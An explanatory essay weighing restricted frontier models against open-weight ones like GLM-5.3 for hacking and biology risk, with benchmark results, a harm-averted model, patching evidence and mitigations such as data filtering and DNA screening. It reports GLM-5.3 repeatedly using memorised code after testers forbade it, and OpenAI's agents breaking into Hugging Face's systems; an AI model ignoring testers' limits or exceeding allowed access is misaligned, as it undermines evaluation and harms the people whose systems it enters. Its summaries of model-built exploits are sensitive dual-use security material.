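Some of the errors make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than Epoch AI can measure.

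GLM-5.3 may also have recognised some of the answers. Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue. Memorised code would be less help to an attacker studying a hospital's private software. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used memorised code even after the testers had forbidden it.

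Other errors make the open models look less dangerous than they are. AISI made no special effort to improve their performance, whereas a serious attacker might spend weeks doing so. Open models are also cheaper. One long network attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker can use the savings to try more often. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success.

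An average score can also hide the point at which a model becomes much more dangerous. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack. A model that completes 80% of the steps may earn a respectable score and still leave the hardest part to a human expert.

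How far GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's models on ExploitBench depends on the scoring and on which model it is compared with. The test uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, and tracks how far a model gets towards a working exploit. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Z.ai's own unverified scores were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and used the older Mythos Preview for comparison. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had managed.

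The open model's progress was also sudden. In the summer, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot's latest model, on ExploitBench. It scored 32%, according to CAISI, beating GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder puts the average for the leading American models at about 76%. Someone relying on those results might have expected to wait longer for an open model that could finish exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview.

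These results don't show that GLM-5.3 has caught up with the best closed models of autumn 2026. It completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a slightly different test. AISI's simulated networks also lack defenders who respond to an attack, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-run company. But a weaker model is enough for an attacker if it can already break into the systems he cares about.

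### What a few months are worth

The benefit of restricting a model has two parts. While the lag lasts, the controls stop some of the harm that attackers would otherwise do. Afterwards, attackers may do less harm because defenders used the time to close some of the openings. A simple model of the total is

*h* × *s* × *L* + *h* × *r* × *T*

where *h* is the monthly harm without controls, *s* is the share that the controls stop, and *L* is the lag in months. In the second part, *r* is the share of openings that defenders close, and *T* is the number of later months for which the repairs still make a difference.

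Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncontrolled model would cause 10 units of harm a month and that controls stop 90% of it. Restriction then averts 36 units if open models catch up in four months and 63 if they take seven. If defenders fix 30% of the weaknesses before then, harm after open models catch up is 7 units a month instead of 10. Over the following year, that averts another 36 units, as much as the four-month restriction.

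These figures overstate the benefit of restriction, because an attacker who can't use the best model may use an older open one. Suppose blocked attackers can still do 40% as much harm this way as they would with the best model. The controls then avert only 5.4 units of harm a month instead of 9. Restriction also keeps the model from defenders who don't get approval. If they could have prevented 2 units of harm a month with it, the net benefit falls to 3.4 units.

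| Assumptions, each added to those above it | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Controls stop 90% of the harm | 36 | 63 |
| Blocked attackers use weaker open models | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| Excluded defenders could have prevented 2 units a month | 13.6 | 23.8 |
| Approved defenders close 30% of the openings, counted over the next year | 49.6 | 59.8 |

Under the less favorable assumptions, repairs provide most of the benefit, so a company that restricts a model but does little to get flaws fixed would achieve much less than one that works to get them fixed before the restriction ends. Z.ai's two-week delay would avert at most 4.5 units in this calculation, plus whatever its partners' repairs averted.

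The harm rate wouldn't jump to its full level on the day an open model appears, because attackers need time to learn what it can do. Closed models also keep improving. If developers restrict each new one, attackers will always be working with abilities that defenders have already had for some months. This benefit recurs with each new model, provided that defenders keep up.

### What defenders fixed

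Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This count does not show how many of them were fixed.

Firefox is the best evidence that defenders can turn such discoveries into fixes quickly. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. That is about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months combined.

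Access to a restricted model explains only part of that improvement. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits better techniques for steering the models and filtering out their mistakes. In February, before Glasswing existed, the generally available Opus 4.6 had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities. Anthropic says Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla might therefore have made some of April's fixes without Mythos Preview, though probably more slowly.

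Firefox is also an unusually favourable case. Mozilla has a professional security team and can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people in a normal browser update. Many other systems have neither advantage. The owner of an old router, for example, may never hear that an update exists. In Anthropic's September tests, people working with GLM-5.3 found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for networked devices.

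Published fixes can also help attackers. An N-day exploit is an exploit for a flaw that is already public. Writing one used to take considerable expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also produced eight attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine.

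An open model can now do some of this too. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarised an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, it turned these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, for $20.40. The work took eight hours, 20 minutes of which needed a person's attention.

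A company that publishes hundreds of fixes a month but takes weeks to distribute them may show attackers which flaws they can still exploit. Mozilla could reduce this risk by publishing and shipping fixes closer together. A hospital that tests each update for a month before installing it has a harder problem, because a faulty update could also disrupt patients' care.

The published figures don't show whether Glasswing closed 30% of the openings, as in the invented example, because 10,000 flaws could be most of the dangerous ones or a small fraction. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. So some serious openings remained after five months, even in the kind of software that security teams examine most closely.

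A better test would use GLM-5.3 itself. Researchers could give it the April and September versions of the same programs and count how many flaws it can exploit in each. If it exploited 100 flaws in the April versions and 70 in the September ones, the repairs would have reduced the number of exploitable flaws by about 30%, at least for that model and those programs.

### Biology has no equivalent of a patch

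In biology, the second part of the benefit is close to zero over a few months, because no quick fix exists for a pathogen. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an uncontrolled model would cause an average of one serious outbreak per 100 years. A four-month restriction that prevented 90% of these outbreaks would avert 0.003 outbreaks on average. Once an open model caught up, the risk would return to one outbreak per 100 years and stay there.

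The restriction still has some value, since 0.003 of a very deadly outbreak could be many lives. But a short delay removes only a small part of a risk that then continues for decades. The case for never publishing a model's weights is therefore stronger if the model could help someone make a pathogen than if it is good at hacking. A delay of several years would be more useful, because governments could use it to improve disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines more quickly.

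The length of the lag in biology is also much less certain. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. But that result measures safeguards, and a model can answer freely without knowing enough to help an expert.

### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for assessing open models more fairly, and it sets out steps for judging a release's marginal risk. An analyst should identify a specific threat, work out how bad it would be without open models and which defences already exist, look for evidence that open models make it worse, and consider how hard any new risk would be to defend against. A study that shows only that an open model can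 write a phishing email does not establish marginal risk, because people could already write phishing emails.

Using this method in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. GLM-5.3 changes the first assessment much more than the method. When an open model can build a complete attack on a browser for the price of a laptop, it is hard to argue that older tools already gave most criminals the same ability.

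The same reasoning weakens the case for keeping a model restricted after an open one has matched it. If GLM-5.3 can do nearly everything Mythos Preview can, wider access to Mythos Preview adds little to what an attacker can already do. A provider that never relaxed its limits would be restricting capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic already ties some of Fable's safeguards to what other models can do.

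However, marginal risk can mislead when each release becomes the baseline for the next. If ten models come out one after another and each adds only a little to what the previous one could do, a developer could defend every release as nearly harmless, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools that existed a year earlier.

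Openness has benefits that a count of attacks does not measure. AISI mentions that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. The businesses that lost Fable overnight in June would probably have valued a model that nobody could withdraw. Researchers can also study an open-weight model's internal workings, as AISI does in some of its own safety research.

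Open models also help defenders. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

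Papadatos seems right about hospitals, and Delangue seems right about organisations like his own, whose engineers can put a new model to work immediately. Open release helps those organisations far more than it helps hospitals. Restriction also favours better-equipped organisations, since those that pass a provider's vetting tend to have capable security teams. Under either policy, a small hospital depends on somebody else to find the flaws in its systems and deliver the fixes.

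Many of the benefits of openness also don't require the most dangerous abilities. A law firm that wants to keep its documents on its own computers can use an open model that is mediocre at exploiting browsers. The strongest objection to restriction therefore concerns security researchers who need the ability that the provider withholds. The approval schemes are slow and imperfect, and attackers don't apply to them. The blogger jyn, who fears that anyone with some savings can now run attacks day and night with GLM-5.3-Flash, still thinks Glasswing and Daybreak did "a lot of good" by getting flaws fixed first. The fairest judgement on the cybersecurity programmes so far is probably that they were worth having while the lag lasted, even though they made work harder for honest people.

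### Misuse that nobody can watch

Reports on the misuse of open-weight models are less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own customers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on a version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service with Claude's help also ran on local models, which Anthropic could not shut off.

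These cases became known because the researchers published their work and the consultant also used a monitored service. If he had used only open models, Anthropic would have had no records to investigate. The shortage of detailed cases is therefore weak evidence of how common such misuse is. Without such records, investigators have to rely on what they can recover from victims and seized computers, and even then it can be hard to tell which model wrote the malicious code.

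Better evidence would need cooperation from outside the AI companies. Police forces and security firms could record which models they find on attackers' machines and when. If open models appeared in these records only a few weeks after release, the harm rate would rise faster than AISI's lag alone suggests, and defenders would have to finish their repairs before release rather than shortly after.

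### Making an open model safer before release

A developer that wants to publish weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of training the model to refuse to share it. The developer filters the training text, for example by removing papers on how to make viruses more transmissible. An attacker then can't get the knowledge just by undoing the refusal training, and has to train the model on the material, which takes data and expertise.

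*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data had been filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, much more than models with other protections. The filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker could get some of the help back by supplying the right papers, if he knew which ones to find.

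Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to almost everyone without knowing how to grow a dangerous virus. But hacking depends on the same understanding of programs that makes a model good at writing and repairing them, so a developer can't remove the ability to hack without making the model worse at programming. The experiment used small models, and a much larger one may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

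Filtering takes some effort and makes the model worse for some legitimate researchers. A developer could publish the filtered model and offer biologists the full version through a monitored API. This would keep most of the benefits of openness and limit the dangerous capabilities to people the developer can identify.

### Controls outside the developer's API

Someone who downloads a large model still has to run it. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Many users will rent a server or pay a company that already hosts the model. That company can apply its own checks, though a rejected customer can look for a host with looser rules.

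Checks by server hosts also become less effective over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A hacking ability that needs a rented server today might therefore run on a gaming computer by late 2027. Until then, the checks can delay people with little money, but not a state agency or criminal group that owns its hardware.

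A company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders at a later stage by comparing each one with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. This works regardless of which model the customer used, because someone with a working plan from an uncontrolled model would still need the DNA. Buyers may evade screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen, dividing a sequence among several orders or requesting a modified sequence that the software fails to recognise. Screening is still one of the most valuable measures available because it keeps working after an open model catches up. Software exploits have no single checkpoint of this kind, since an attacker can create and use them without buying any physical material.

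Developers could also agree to delay publishing their weights. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 suggests that even a company committed to publishing will accept a short wait, and DeepSeek's policy allows it to withhold the weights of its most capable models. With the invented figures used earlier, extending a two-week delay to three months would raise the harm averted from 4.5 units to 27, before counting repairs. Developers might find it easier to agree on a condition than on a fixed period. For instance, a company could give its model to the maintainers of widely used software and publish the weights once they had fixed the worst flaws the model found.

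Any such agreement would be fragile, because a company that waits may lose customers to its rivals, and a single early release would end the benefit for everyone. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by asking all developers to wait, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release has so far left out open-weight models. American rules would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, so an effective agreement would have to include them, and probably both governments.

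Closed developers can lengthen the lag before open models catch up by making their own models harder to distil. They have less influence over Chinese laboratories' own research, and none over models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3. The remaining defence against misuse of GLM-5.3 is to repair software faster than people can use the model to attack it.
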